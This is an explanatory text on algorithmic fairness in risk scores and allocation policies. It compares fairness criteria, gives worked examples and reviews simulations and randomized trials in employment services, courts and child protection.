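| Policy | New crimes, group 1 | New crimes, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 58% | 52% | 6 points |
| The judge's decisions | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
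| Detain everyone | 42% | 28% | 14 points |

Compared with releasing everyone, the judge's decisions reduce offending in both groups but widen the gap between them from 6 to 10 points. In group 1, the judge detains 70 preventable and 30 backlash cases, so the number of offenders falls by 40, or 8 points. In group 2, the judge detains 80 preventable and 20 backlash cases, so the number falls by 60, or 12 points. The detention rate is 50% in each of these strata in both groups, but group 2 contains more preventable cases and fewer backlash cases. Principal fairness equalizes rates within strata but does not limit differences that come from the sizes of the strata. Group 1 also has more detention and a smaller reduction in crime.

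Counterfactual fairness does not close the gap either. In Clara's school, where 40 girls and 20 boys would fail the exam without tutoring, the four lottery rules lead to these results.

| Who qualifies for a tutor | Girls who fail, on average | Boys who fail, on average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who would have failed as a boy | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Anyone who would have failed as a girl | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
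| Anyone who would fail without a tutor, with half the places for each sex | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Anyone who would fail without a tutor | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The first two rules are counterfactually fair, but only the second narrows the gap. It gives half of the boys' places to boys who would pass anyway, and helps no more girls than the first rule does. The third rule satisfies demographic parity but leaves the gap at 20, because it helps equal numbers of girls and boys pass who would otherwise fail. The fourth satisfies counterfactual equalized odds and halves the gap, because the tutor works equally well for both sexes.

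*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *action fairness*, which concerns the decisions that groups receive, from *outcome fairness*, which concerns the results. In one version of these definitions, a training programme meets action fairness if women and men with the same recorded features have the same chance of a place. It meets outcome fairness if these women and men also have the same average outcome under the policy. Poor transport, care duties or money troubles can prevent some participants from finishing the course or benefiting from it, so equal chances of a place do not guarantee equal average outcomes. In data on an entrepreneurship training programme, Bian and colleagues found that one demographic group was nearly 20% less likely than another to obtain an internship. A training centre can impose action fairness directly by ignoring group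 membership in its decisions. It can influence outcomes only through those decisions, and there may be no policy that makes outcomes equal.

### Errors, procedures and allocations

Defenders of the criteria can accept this arithmetic but deny that the first premise describes their aims. Coston and colleagues wanted to assess risk, and Imai and Jiang wanted to prevent discrimination among people whom a decision would affect in the same way. Neither group offered its criterion as a measure of inequality in outcomes, so the examples count against treating a passed test as evidence that a policy will reduce inequality, but they do not refute the criteria.

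Unequal prediction errors can be wrong whatever their effect on inequality between groups. In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022) argue that an institution such as a job centre often has a monopoly on what it allocates, so people its model misjudges have nowhere else to go. If the model made systematically larger errors for left-handed people, they would have grounds for complaint even though no law protects them as a group. Kuppler and colleagues therefore propose *error fairness*, which requires that prediction errors be unrelated to any feature of a person, recorded or not. They suggest testing it by measuring how much of the variation in errors the recorded features explain. A low figure does not prove error fairness, because the errors may still depend on something unrecorded.

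A fair procedure can also matter apart from its results. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, describes an employer who thinks women are generally incapable of hard work and marks a female applicant down for her gender. He hires her anyway because her education and experience are much better than the male applicant's, but his reasoning is still objectionable even though the result is not.

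A second employer prefers applicants whose parents have long worked for the firm, because such recruits really do become productive sooner. Non-Christian applicants are less likely to have such a parent, perhaps because many are children of recent immigrants, so equally talented people have unequal chances. This employer's beliefs are true, but the distribution of jobs is unjust if equal talent and effort should bring equal opportunities. Someone who looked only at who got the jobs would find fault with the second employer but overlook what the first did wrong.

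Beigang concludes that *predictive fairness* and *allocative fairness* are separate questions. Predictive fairness is about whether predictions contain a systematic bias against a group. Allocative fairness is about whether the decision rule distributes a good according to the right principle for that good. Beigang considers each necessary but not sufficient.

In Beigang's example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' academic success. The model correctly sorts all eight applicants into likely and unlikely to succeed, and its average errors are equal for applicants with and without dyslexia. The university admits two of the four applicants without dyslexia and one of the four with it. If dyslexia should not affect a person's chance of admission, this allocation is unfair, and more accurate predictions would not change that, though a different admission threshold for dyslexic applicants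 might.

The distinction between prediction and allocation also weakens some older objections to fairness criteria. For example, Hardt and colleagues objected that even a perfect predictor can fail demographic parity. Beigang replies that demographic parity makes sense only as a rule for allocating goods, which a university or bank can still follow after making perfect predictions.

Kuppler and colleagues use the word "fairness" for predictions and "justice" for allocation rules. They describe four possible principles for allocation rules: equality, desert, need and efficiency. In one of their examples, two units of a good are available for three candidates, whose outcomes would improve by two, three and four points. Under efficiency, the units go to the second and third candidates, who gain most. Under equality of outcomes, they go to the first and third, because this leaves the three candidates'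 outcomes closest together. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same outcome, is 0.24 under the efficient allocation and 0.05 under the equal-outcomes allocation.

In the 100-place example, the centre could close the gap by changing only the allocation and keeping its predictor. If it took ten places at random from flagged people in the second group and gave them to randomly chosen unflagged people in the first, about 21.3 people in each group would stay unemployed. The total number who stay unemployed would rise from 40 to about 42.7, because fewer of the ten new recipients need the training than of the ten people who lost their places. The predictor would still satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, but the decisions would not.

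This supports Kuppler and colleagues' claim that fair predictions and just allocations need not conflict. But prediction and allocation interact. In Zezulka and Genin's Swiss simulation, constraining the predictions while keeping the rest of the policy the same led to a larger gender gap. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* accordingly treats fairness as a property of the prediction and decision rule together.

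Separating the questions does not by itself answer the one about outcomes, because allocative fairness, as Beigang defines it, concerns who receives a good and not the good's effect. A centre that gives course places to people in need can be following a defensible principle even when the course barely works for one group. Of the rules that Kuppler and colleagues describe, only equality of outcomes aims directly at reducing inequality after the allocation, and it requires an estimate of how much each candidate would gain.

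A centre may still have good reasons to choose participants by need. Liu and colleagues note that giving priority to people who would fare worst without help fits common ideas of what they are owed, even if others would gain more. How much total benefit a centre gives up by doing so depends on whether the people at highest risk are also those the programme helps most. Liu and colleagues want institutions to investigate this and to state openly whether they aim to reach the neediest people or those who would benefit most.

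## Measuring a policy's effect on an outcome gap

In the 100-place example, we knew how many people in each group needed help, who would get a place and how often the course worked. A real employment service has to estimate all of this. It can forecast the outcome gap from its records before changing anything, or try the new policy on some people and compare them with the rest.

### Forecasting from existing records

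Zezulka and Genin prove that, under five assumptions, a service can calculate each group's future rate of long-term unemployment from data it already has and a description of the new policy:

P_new(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P_old(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x, D = d) × P_old(X = x | A = a) × P_new(D = d | A = a, X = x).

"Old" and "new" stand for the time before and after the change. The sum runs over every combination of features x and decision d that occurs under the new policy, and each term multiplies three factors:

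- *The outcome rate* is the share of people in group a with features x who became long-term unemployed after decision d.
- *The composition* is the share of group a that has features x.
- *The allocation rule* is the chance that someone in group a with features x gets decision d under the new policy.

The service takes the outcome rate and the composition from old records, but has to work out the allocation rule from its plans. The forecast gap is the difference between the results for women and men.

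Suppose a centre records only whether jobseekers have care duties, which 40% of women and 10% of men do. Equal numbers of women and men register, and the centre has training places for 30% of them. It has been allocating places by lottery and now wants to favour people with care duties. The figures below are invented and are the same for women and men.

| | With care duties | Without |
|---|---|---|
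| Long-term unemployed, if trained | 50% | 30% |
| Long-term unemployed, if untrained | 70% | 40% |
| Chance of a place, old lottery | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a place, new policy | 60% | 20% |

Under the new policy, 58% of people with care duties (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70%) would become long-term unemployed, compared with 38% of people without. The rate would be 46% for women (0.4 × 58% + 0.6 × 38%) and 40% for men. Under the lottery, the rates would be 47.8% and 39.7%. The new policy would narrow the gap between women and men from 8.1 to 6 points with the same number of places, but men's rate would rise slightly.

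### When the assumptions fail

Three of the five assumptions have already appeared: consistency, unconfoundedness and no unprecedented decisions. Here consistency and unconfoundedness must hold both before and after the change.

Consistency fails if one entry in the records covers different situations. The Swiss employment service recorded "no programme" both for people it had decided not to send on one and for people who found work before it had assigned them to anything. Including the second group would make "no programme" look more effective than it was. Zezulka and Genin therefore estimated when each person without a programme would have started one, and excluded the 5,076 people who had found work by then.

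Unconfoundedness fails if caseworkers acted on something relevant to the outcome that they did not record. For example, they may have reserved places for people whom an employer had already promised to hire. The course would then look more effective than it is, and a policy that gave the places to others would help them less than predicted. This problem is common, and Zezulka and Genin cite "We Would Never Write That Down", a 2021 study of how caseworkers classify unemployed people.

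The assumption of no unprecedented decisions fails if the new policy would send women on a welding course that only men have taken. The assumption also limits the theorem to changes in who gets the existing programmes, so a service that wants to introduce a new one needs evidence from elsewhere.

The fourth assumption is *stable effects*: for people with given features, each programme must work as well after the change as before. The main threat is *displacement*, where a trainee gets a job that someone else would have had. Suppose 100 jobseekers take a course and 100 similar ones do not, and that 60 in each group would have stayed unemployed without the course. The course gets 20 trainees into work, but 15 of them take jobs that people in the untrained group would have got. This leaves 40 trained and 75 untrained people unemployed. The course seems to lower unemployment by 35 points, although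 the total has fallen only from 120 to 115. If the service trained all 200 people, the formula would forecast 80 unemployed. If the course still added only 5 jobs per 100 trainees, the true number would be 110.

The economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues looked for displacement in a French experiment, published in 2013, on job placement help for young, educated jobseekers. They randomly varied the share of jobseekers offered help in each of 235 local areas. Part of the gain for those offered help came at the expense of those who were not, especially where the labour market was weak.

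The effect of displacement on the outcome gap depends on who would otherwise have got the jobs. If trained women fill jobs that men would have got, the gender gap narrows by more than the women gain, but it may not narrow at all if they fill jobs that other women would have got.

The last assumption, *no feedback*, is that the people who register after the change have the same mix of features as those who registered before it. Zezulka and Genin concede that this is strictly false, because some people who go through a programme will lose their new jobs and register again with different records. They expect the effect to be small, because far more people are in work than out of it, and the service's decisions affect few of them.

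A recession could violate several assumptions at once. People from previously secure industries would register, the service might have no record of how programmes work for them, and everyone's prospects would worsen. Zezulka and Genin reply that they want to isolate the policy's effect, other things equal, and do not try to predict the state of the economy. This is a good reply if the recession raises unemployment by the same amount with or without the policy, but it is weaker if training stops working for lack of vacancies, because the policy's effect then changes too.

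### The Swiss simulation

Zezulka and Genin applied the theorem to their 2003 Swiss records of jobseekers aged 24 to 55. They kept only the German-speaking cantons, fitted their models on half of the people and simulated policies on the other 32,148. The service had seven options: no programme, vocational training, computer courses, language courses, job-search programmes, employment programmes and personality training.

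They first estimated how each option would affect each person, using a doubly robust method and the caseworkers' assessments. On average, vocational training and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points and language courses by about 5, compared with no programme. Job-search and employment programmes raised it by two to three points. Yet 5,868 people in the simulated group had gone on a job-search programme, and only 869 on vocational training or a computer course.

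They then computed three sets of risk scores from data available at registration. One set was unconstrained, one was pushed towards demographic parity and one towards equal opportunity. The constraints were only approximately met. For example, the equal-opportunity version reduced the gap in true positive rates from 17 points to 4. All three sets were about 64% accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have distinguished them.

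Each set of scores produced two priority lists. The Flemish-style list starts with the people at highest risk. The Austrian-style list starts with those between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk and puts everyone else behind them in random order. This simplifies the real Austrian plan, which used fixed cutoffs on two separate predictions. Zezulka and Genin worked down each list and gave each person either the programme with the best estimated effect among those with room, or one chosen at random. They treat these two ways of assigning programmes as the best and worst that caseworkers might do.

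The table shows long-term unemployment rates for the Flemish-style list with individually chosen programmes. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rates shown.

| Risk scores | Places | Women | Men | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual decisions) | As in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 | 41.4% |
| Unconstrained | As in 2003 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 | 38.6% |
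| Demographic parity | As in 2003 | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 | 38.6% |
| Equal opportunity | As in 2003 | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 | 38.6% |
| Unconstrained | Five times as many | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 | 34.6% |
| Demographic parity | Five times as many | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 | 34.5% |
| Equal opportunity | Five times as many | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 | 34.5% |

The unconstrained scores narrowed the gap, and both constraints reversed most or all of that narrowing. Women had a higher risk on average, so the unconstrained scores put more of them near the top of the list, where they got more of the places on effective courses. The constraints made women's scores more like men's, which underestimated women's risk and moved them down the list. Women and men then got roughly equal numbers of effective places and benefited about equally, so the gap stayed close to its original size.

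With the number of places fixed at its 2003 level, these effects are small. The simulation included about 14,100 women and 18,000 men, so the equal-opportunity constraint left roughly 70 more women and 70 fewer men long-term unemployed than the unconstrained scores did. Zezulka and Genin also claim in their abstract that the constraints undermine efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall, but their results do not support this. The overall rate was 38.6% with or without a constraint, and it was very slightly lower with a constraint when there were five times as many places.

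The gap between citizens and non-citizens was much larger, at 15.8 points. The unconstrained Flemish-style policy reduced it to 9.5 points, and to 4.6 with five times as many places. The constraints concerned only gender, but they also affected this gap. With five times as many places and the Austrian-style list, for example, the gap was 5.3 points without a constraint and about 6.5 with either one.

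The Austrian-style list was no more efficient. With individually chosen programmes, both it and the Flemish-style list led to the same overall rates (38.6% and 34.6%), but the Austrian-style list led to slightly larger gender gaps (3.4 and 1.2 points).

Choosing the right programme mattered more than the order of the list. When Zezulka and Genin assigned programmes at random from the Flemish-style list, overall long-term unemployment was 40.0% instead of 38.6%, and the gender gap was 3.6 points instead of 3.2. With five times as many places, unemployment was 38.3% instead of 34.6%, and the gap was 2.2 points instead of 0.9.

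The true gain from choosing a programme for each person is probably smaller than estimated. The same estimates are used to choose each person's programme and to predict how well it will work, so overestimating a programme's effect makes it more likely to be chosen and also makes the result look better. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in these estimates. The results for five times as many places also depend heavily on the assumption that effects would stay the same if 4,345 people took vocational or computer courses instead of the 869 who did. If the additional trainees competed for the same vacancies, the forecast gap of 0.9 points would be too optimistic.

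The simulation also tested only demographic parity and equal opportunity, measured on recorded outcomes, and not counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or counterfactual fairness. Zezulka and Genin argue against these untested criteria on the grounds that outcomes lie downstream of the score, but they did not measure the criteria's effects. Equal opportunity on Y⁰ would probably change the scores in much the same way as equal opportunity on recorded outcomes, because about three-quarters of the people in the simulation got no programme, and for them the recorded outcome is Y⁰. A researcher could check this guess with the same theorem, by building an allocation rule from scores that satisfy the criterion.

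### Randomizing who sees the score

When a person makes the final decision, the allocation rule is the hardest part of the formula to know in advance. Zezulka and Genin could only bound it, by assuming that caseworkers choose programmes either very well or at random. An evaluation after deployment can observe what decision-makers do, but a simple before-and-after comparison is often misleading. Liu and colleagues point out that court risk tools often arrive alongside wider prosecution reforms, so it is hard to tell which reduced the number of people in jail.

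A randomized trial avoids this problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrestee's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. From mid-2017, court staff gave the judge the scores and a recommendation if the case number was even, and nothing if it was odd. The judge then required either cash bail or only a signed promise to return to court.

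*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* analysed 1,891 of these cases, with one year of follow-up. The published counts give these shares of arrestees who had to post cash bail:

| | Judge without the scores | Judge with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 16% |
| Men | 26% | 28% |
| Non-white men | 29% | 30% |
| White men | 24% | 27% |

Showing the scores to the judge had little effect on decisions overall, but the gap between women and men grew from about 5 points to 12. The gap between white and non-white men changed little.

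The researchers then measured principal fairness. Women were already less likely to have to post bail than men with the same potential outcomes, and the scores appeared to increase this difference. For new violent crime, the increase was statistically significant among people whom bail would have stopped from offending and among those who would have offended anyway. These strata are small, since only 109 people in the whole sample were arrested for a violent crime. Assigning people to strata also requires assuming monotonicity and unconfoundedness. Among men, the scores had no statistically significant effect on racial fairness.

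Arrests for new crimes were almost the same in both halves of the trial, at 28.0% without the scores and 27.3% with them. The judge's decisions moved further from principal fairness without any clear change in outcomes, so an evaluation has to measure both the fairness of decisions and their outcomes.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the data to find out whether the scores helped the judge to distinguish people who would offend if released from those who would not. This is a question about Y⁰, and randomization makes it possible to answer it without assuming unconfoundedness. Let D = 1 stand for cash bail. The share of cases in which the judge released someone who then offended is P(D = 0, Y = 1), which the records contain. The share in which the judge required bail unnecessarily is

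P(D = 1, Y⁰ = 0) = P(Y⁰ = 0) − P(D = 0, Y = 0).

P(Y⁰ = 0) is unknown, but it is the same in both halves of the trial because the case numbers split the cases by chance. It cancels when we subtract one half's result from the other's, leaving the change in unnecessary bail. The same calculation works separately for women and men, so a trial can show whether a tool has changed either kind of mistake more for one group.

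The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made as many mistakes as before. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because they would have led to more unnecessary bail. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the lack of improvement holds across gender and race.

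A larger trial covers 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges decided from written files, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officers' statements, which makes unconfoundedness much more plausible. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report that the judges released 24% of arrestees without cash bail when they saw the recommendation and 18% when they did not. But even when they saw it, they required cash bail against its advice in 46% of all cases. The paper evaluates these decisions by their expected value, which depends on both potential outcomes and can, for example, count the detention of a safe person as a loss.

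### Judges who depart from the advice

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges used it. In a talk with the same title, Doleac (2019) reported that people who scored just above the low-risk cutoff were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it. Since the two groups are otherwise similar, the score must have influenced judges.

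It did not lead to a detectable fall in incarceration or crime, because judges often departed from the advice in systematic ways. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges were more lenient than the score recommended towards some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and employment, and gave black defendants longer sentences relative to the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the racial difference as a possible sign of bias, but it could also reflect facts that judges knew and that were missing from the records.

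Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but young offenders would have received longer sentences. Judges' discretion therefore protected young offenders, whom the score treated harshly, but it may have harmed black defendants. An auditor who tested only the score would have found its harshness toward young people and missed the possible harm to black defendants.

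### A trial that measured gaps in harm

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured disparities in outcomes as well as decisions. Their trial ran in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. A household that was reported again stayed in the same half.

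Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records and combined six kinds of visit, such as those for injuries, into an index of harm. They used this index as their main outcome rather than later reports to child protection, which depend on who is watching the family. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and injury admissions fell by 21% (p = 0.068). The number of investigations did not change.

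Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered more harm than others, and so did Black children, though that difference was imprecisely estimated. With the score, these gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills corrected after finding an error in how the statistical software handled their data. They argue that, based on the figures, the score is still unlikely to have widened the gaps by ethnicity, gender and income.

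The effect on investigations was more striking. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than others when the teams had no access to the score, and about equally likely when they did. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all risk levels, access to the score reduced investigations of Black children by 13 points, though this estimate is imprecise.

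The teams investigated children with high and low scores at almost the same rate, whether or not they could see the score. The score summarized a family's history, while the teams also considered the new allegation, which the model did not use. They seem to have used the score to interpret that allegation, and they shifted investigations towards children who later proved to be at greater risk. A forecast of the effect that assumed high scores lead to investigations would therefore have used the wrong allocation rule. Grimon and Mills also estimate that following the score mechanically would have produced worse results on both harm and equity than the teams' decisions did, although the trial did not test this directly.

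Grimon and Mills also looked for a form of displacement. The county can investigate only so many families, so helping children in one half of the trial might have harmed children in the other half. If so, children without a score should have fared worse on days when more of the other families had one. The estimates show no sign of this, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

### How large a trial has to be

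A change in a gap is harder to detect than a change in an average, because it is the difference between the effects on two groups, each estimated from only part of the sample. If the groups are equally large, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of this difference is twice that of the overall effect. If one group makes up 3.6% of the sample, as Black children did in Colorado, it is more than five times as large. The overall effect on harm had a standard error of 0.025, so the standard error for the change in the racial gap would be about 0.13, assuming that harm varies equally in both groups. Only a change of more than about 0.26 standard deviations would then be statistically significant, which is over half the difference in harm between children whom the county later removed from their homes and all the others.

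The Swiss forecasts would be even harder to check. With the 2003 number of places, the gender gap differs by 0.9 points between the simulated policies with and without the equal-opportunity constraint. A simple trial that randomly assigned jobseekers to one of the two policies would need around 370,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. The whole Swiss sample for 2003 contains about 100,000. With five times as many places, the difference is 2.1 points, and the trial would need about 64,000 people.

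For small gaps, a service may have to rely on the forecast and its assumptions. With far fewer people, it can still test parts of the forecast, such as how caseworkers respond to a score or how well a course works. Zezulka and Genin recommend building some randomness into new policies so that researchers can evaluate them later. To detect displacement, a service would have to vary the number of course places between local areas, as Crépon and colleagues did. If it compared individuals in the same labour market, it would count the jobs that trainees take from others as a benefit of the course.

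## Choosing policies by their effect on inequality

A service that can forecast the outcome gap under any allocation rule can also search for the rule with the best forecast, if it defines "best". For example, the centre that records only care duties has places for 30% of its jobseekers and has been allocating them by lottery. The same formula gives forecasts for two other policies.

| Who gets the places | Women long-term unemployed | Men | Gap | Everyone |
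|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by lottery | 47.8% | 39.7% | 8.1 | 43.8% |
| People with care duties first | 43.6% | 40.4% | 3.2 | 42.0% |
| Women only, those with care duties first | 42.0% | 43.0% | −1.0 | 42.5% |

Putting people with care duties first gives the lowest overall rate, because the course helps them twice as much as others. Reserving the places for women reverses the gap, but it raises the overall rate by half a point and leaves men more than three points worse off than under the lottery. A centre that refused to make either group worse off could not adopt either policy, because even the first leaves men slightly worse off.

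### Capping the advantage of privilege

The four researchers who defined counterfactual fairness later turned from predictions to outcomes that an institution influences but does not control. Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*, look for the allocation with the highest total benefit, subject to a budget and to a cap on what anyone gains by belonging to a privileged group. Let d be the full list of who gets funding, and let Yᵢ(a, d) be the outcome of person i if she belonged to group a and the institution chose d. A higher Y is better here. The problem is to maximize

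Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, d) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ]

while funding at most b people and satisfying

E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, d) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] − E[Yᵢ(a′, d) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] < τ

for every person i and every other group a′. The difference on the left is the person's *counterfactual privilege*, and τ is the cap. Each outcome depends on the whole list d because funding one person can affect another.

An earlier version, *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2018), gives a simple example. A city can pay for one of two people to move to a neighbourhood with good transport. The move would add $100,000 to the ten-year income of the person from a minority group and $150,000 to that of the person from the majority, who faces no discrimination. Funding the majority person produces the larger total gain but gives that person a privilege of $50,000. If privilege is capped at any amount below $50,000,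 the subsidy goes to the minority person.

The cap works in only one direction. If it limited the absolute difference, it would also forbid funding the minority person, because she would gain $50,000 less than she would have in the majority group.

The cap covers the whole advantage, including any part that the programme cannot change. If discrimination gives members of the majority an extra $50,000 whether or not they move, no allocation can satisfy a cap below $50,000. Kusner and colleagues think this happens because the intervention is the wrong one for the problem, and that only a better programme can solve it.

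In general, the cap requires a full causal model of how group membership affects every feature. Kusner and colleagues also offer a version that uses only features that group membership does not affect and needs an equation only for the outcome. Experiments could in principle estimate this version, though it still treats race as a cause.

Researchers tested the method on 345 high schools in New York City. In their scenario, the US Department of Education pays for a calculus teacher at 25 schools to raise the share of students who take a college-entrance exam. Many of these schools may lack this advanced class, but students can often take it at a school nearby. The model therefore assumes that a new teacher also benefits the closest schools, with less effect at greater distances. To measure privilege, the researchers compared each school with hypothetical versions of itself whose students were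 all black, all Hispanic or all white.

Without the cap, 23 of the 25 teachers went to majority-white schools, where the model predicted the largest gains. With the tightest cap reported, majority-black and majority-Hispanic schools got the teachers, and majority-white schools regained places as the cap was loosened. The cap limits how much a school's racial mix adds to its result, but it doesn't limit the citywide gap in exam-taking between black and white students.

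### Closing a measured gap

Bynum and colleagues make that gap the objective. Their method, *impact remediation*, minimizes

δ(d) = Σ |μₖ(d) − μₗ(d)|,

where μₖ(d) is the expected rate of the good outcome in group k under allocation d, and the sum runs over pairs of groups. The model has to predict how a calculus teacher changes exam-taking in each group, which requires the usual identification assumptions, but not what would happen to a student of another race.

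They compared the two methods on 490 New York public schools, using 2017–18 data and a budget for 100 schools. About a quarter of Black, Hispanic and American Indian students took the exams, against about 40% of Asian students. The table shows the disparity δ and the relative change in exam-taking.

| What the allocation aims for | Disparity | Black students | White students | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
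| No funding | 1.429 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest disparity | 1.386 | +1.76% | +0.42% | +0.66% |
| Smallest disparity, with no group worse off | 1.394 | +1.78% | +0.74% | +0.85% |
| Largest total, with the cap on privilege | 1.435 | +1.20% | +1.46% | +0.95% |
| Largest total, without the cap | 1.435 | +1.21% | +1.48% | +0.97% |

Kusner and colleagues' method raised exam-taking the most and slightly widened the disparity, with or without the cap. On these data, the smallest cap that any allocation could satisfy was 0.567, or about 57 percentage points of exam-taking, so the cap had little effect. Impact remediation narrowed the disparity, but partly by lowering exam-taking by 1.35% among students of two or more races. A rule against harming any group removed this loss and kept most of the reduction in disparity.

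With funding for a fifth of the schools, even the best allocation reduced the disparity by only 3%. Bynum and colleagues present the study as an illustration and did not test how sensitive it is to the causal model. When they divided students by gender as well as race, the method picked a noticeably different set of schools.

Both studies choose particular schools instead of a rule for future cases. *Counterfactuals for the Future* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2023) shows why the difference matters. In a version of its example, four students take a test. Two have had a preparatory class, which adds one point, and two have not. In each pair, one student scores 1 and the other 2. The rest of a score comes from unrecorded things, such as encouragement at home, which are worth 0, 1 or 2 points with equal probability. The school can tutor two students, and tutoring adds a point.

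If these hidden factors stay the same next year, the school should tutor the two students who scored 1, which will bring all four to a score of 2. Tutoring the two who had no preparatory class would instead leave scores ranging from 1 to 3. If the hidden factors change completely from year to year, last year's low scorers are no more likely than others to need help. Tutoring the students without the class then gives everyone an expected score of 2, whereas tutoring last year's low scorers gives expected scores from 1 to 3. A school choosing among its present students therefore has to judge how long their circumstances will last. A rule for new students can use only recorded features.

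### Giving more weight to the worse-off

Economists have approached the choice of rules through *welfare functions*, which turn a whole distribution of outcomes into one number. Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov first worked out how to learn from an experiment which simple allocation rule would give the highest average outcome. In *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (2019), they replaced the average with welfare functions that give more weight to people lower in the distribution. One of them is

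average income × (1 − Gini coefficient).

With four people, this amounts to weighting the lowest income by 7/16, the next by 5/16, then 3/16 and 1/16. Suppose two women earn €2,000 a month each, and two men earn €1,000 and €4,000. A course would raise one person's monthly pay by €1,000. Welfare rises from about €1,690 to €2,125 if the poorer man takes it, compared with €1,875 if a woman does. The function therefore ranks giving the course to the poorer man highest, because it depends only on individual incomes and not on which groups people belong to. That choice reduces inequality between individuals but doubles the gap between men's and women's average pay from €500 to €1,000.

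These functions also rank policies as a plain average does when an outcome has only two values. If 58% of people find work and everyone else has an outcome of zero, the welfare is 0.58 × 0.58, the square of the employment rate, so a policy with a higher employment rate always scores higher. In the centre with care duties, such a function would rank the three policies by the last column of the table.

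*Fair Policy Targeting* (2023), by Davide Viviano and Jelena Bradic, compares policies by their effects on each group. The method first finds the policies for which no alternative would improve one group's average outcome without worsening the other's. From this set, called a Pareto frontier, it then chooses the least unfair policy by a measure that the policymaker picks. Nilforoshan and colleagues also used a Pareto frontier, but theirs was based on decision-makers' judgements rather than groups' outcomes.

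At the centre, both alternatives to the lottery are on this frontier. A third policy is also on it, which gives places to all women with care duties and the remaining places to a third of the men with care duties and some of the other women. Women and men would both have a rate of 42.3%. If unfairness means the outcome gap, Viviano and Bradic's method would choose this policy, although its overall rate is a third of a percentage point lower than when care duties come first.

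The frontier also excludes a way of narrowing the gap that helps no women. If the centre put people with care duties first and then left empty the places that would go to men, the rates would be 43.6% for women and 43.0% for men, and the gap would almost disappear.

The equal-outcomes policy treats a woman and a man with care duties differently, which the law may forbid. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, instead require the programme a jobseeker gets to be independent of sensitive attributes. On Swiss administrative data, their method came close to equal access while reducing average employment chances relatively little. It mostly moved places among people with weaker ties to the labour market. A small average loss is not enough to judge such a policy, because the gap between groups can still grow, as it did under the constraints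 on scores in Zezulka and Genin's simulation.

Bearth and colleagues acknowledge that equal access can be a mistake. For example, giving native speakers an equal share of places in a course that teaches only the local language would keep them in a class they do not need and prolong their unemployment.

### When equal treatment and equal outcomes conflict

Bian and colleagues also work out when a policy can satisfy both action fairness and outcome fairness. Let p be the chance of a place, which action fairness makes the same for women and men with the same features, and let g₀ and g₁ be the differences between their unemployment rates without and with training. The gap under the policy is

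(1 − p) × g₀ + p × g₁.

Outcome fairness requires this to be zero. That is possible only if g₀ and g₁ have opposite signs or one of them is zero, so training must eliminate or reverse the gap. Three invented cases show the possibilities for people with the same features.

| | Women, untrained | Men, untrained | Women, trained | Men, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training narrows the gap | 50% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
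| Training reverses the gap | 50% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Training barely helps women | 50% | 40% | 42% | 30% |

Where training narrows the gap, giving men and women the same chance of training always leaves a gap of 5 to 10 points. The centre can bring both groups to 35% by training all the women and half of the men, but this violates action fairness. Where training reverses the gap, giving everyone a two-thirds chance of training brings both groups to 33.3%. Where training barely helps women, no policy can make outcomes equal, because even training every woman and no man leaves women two points behind men. When training helps both groups, outcome fairness is possible only if each group does at least as well with training as the other does without it.

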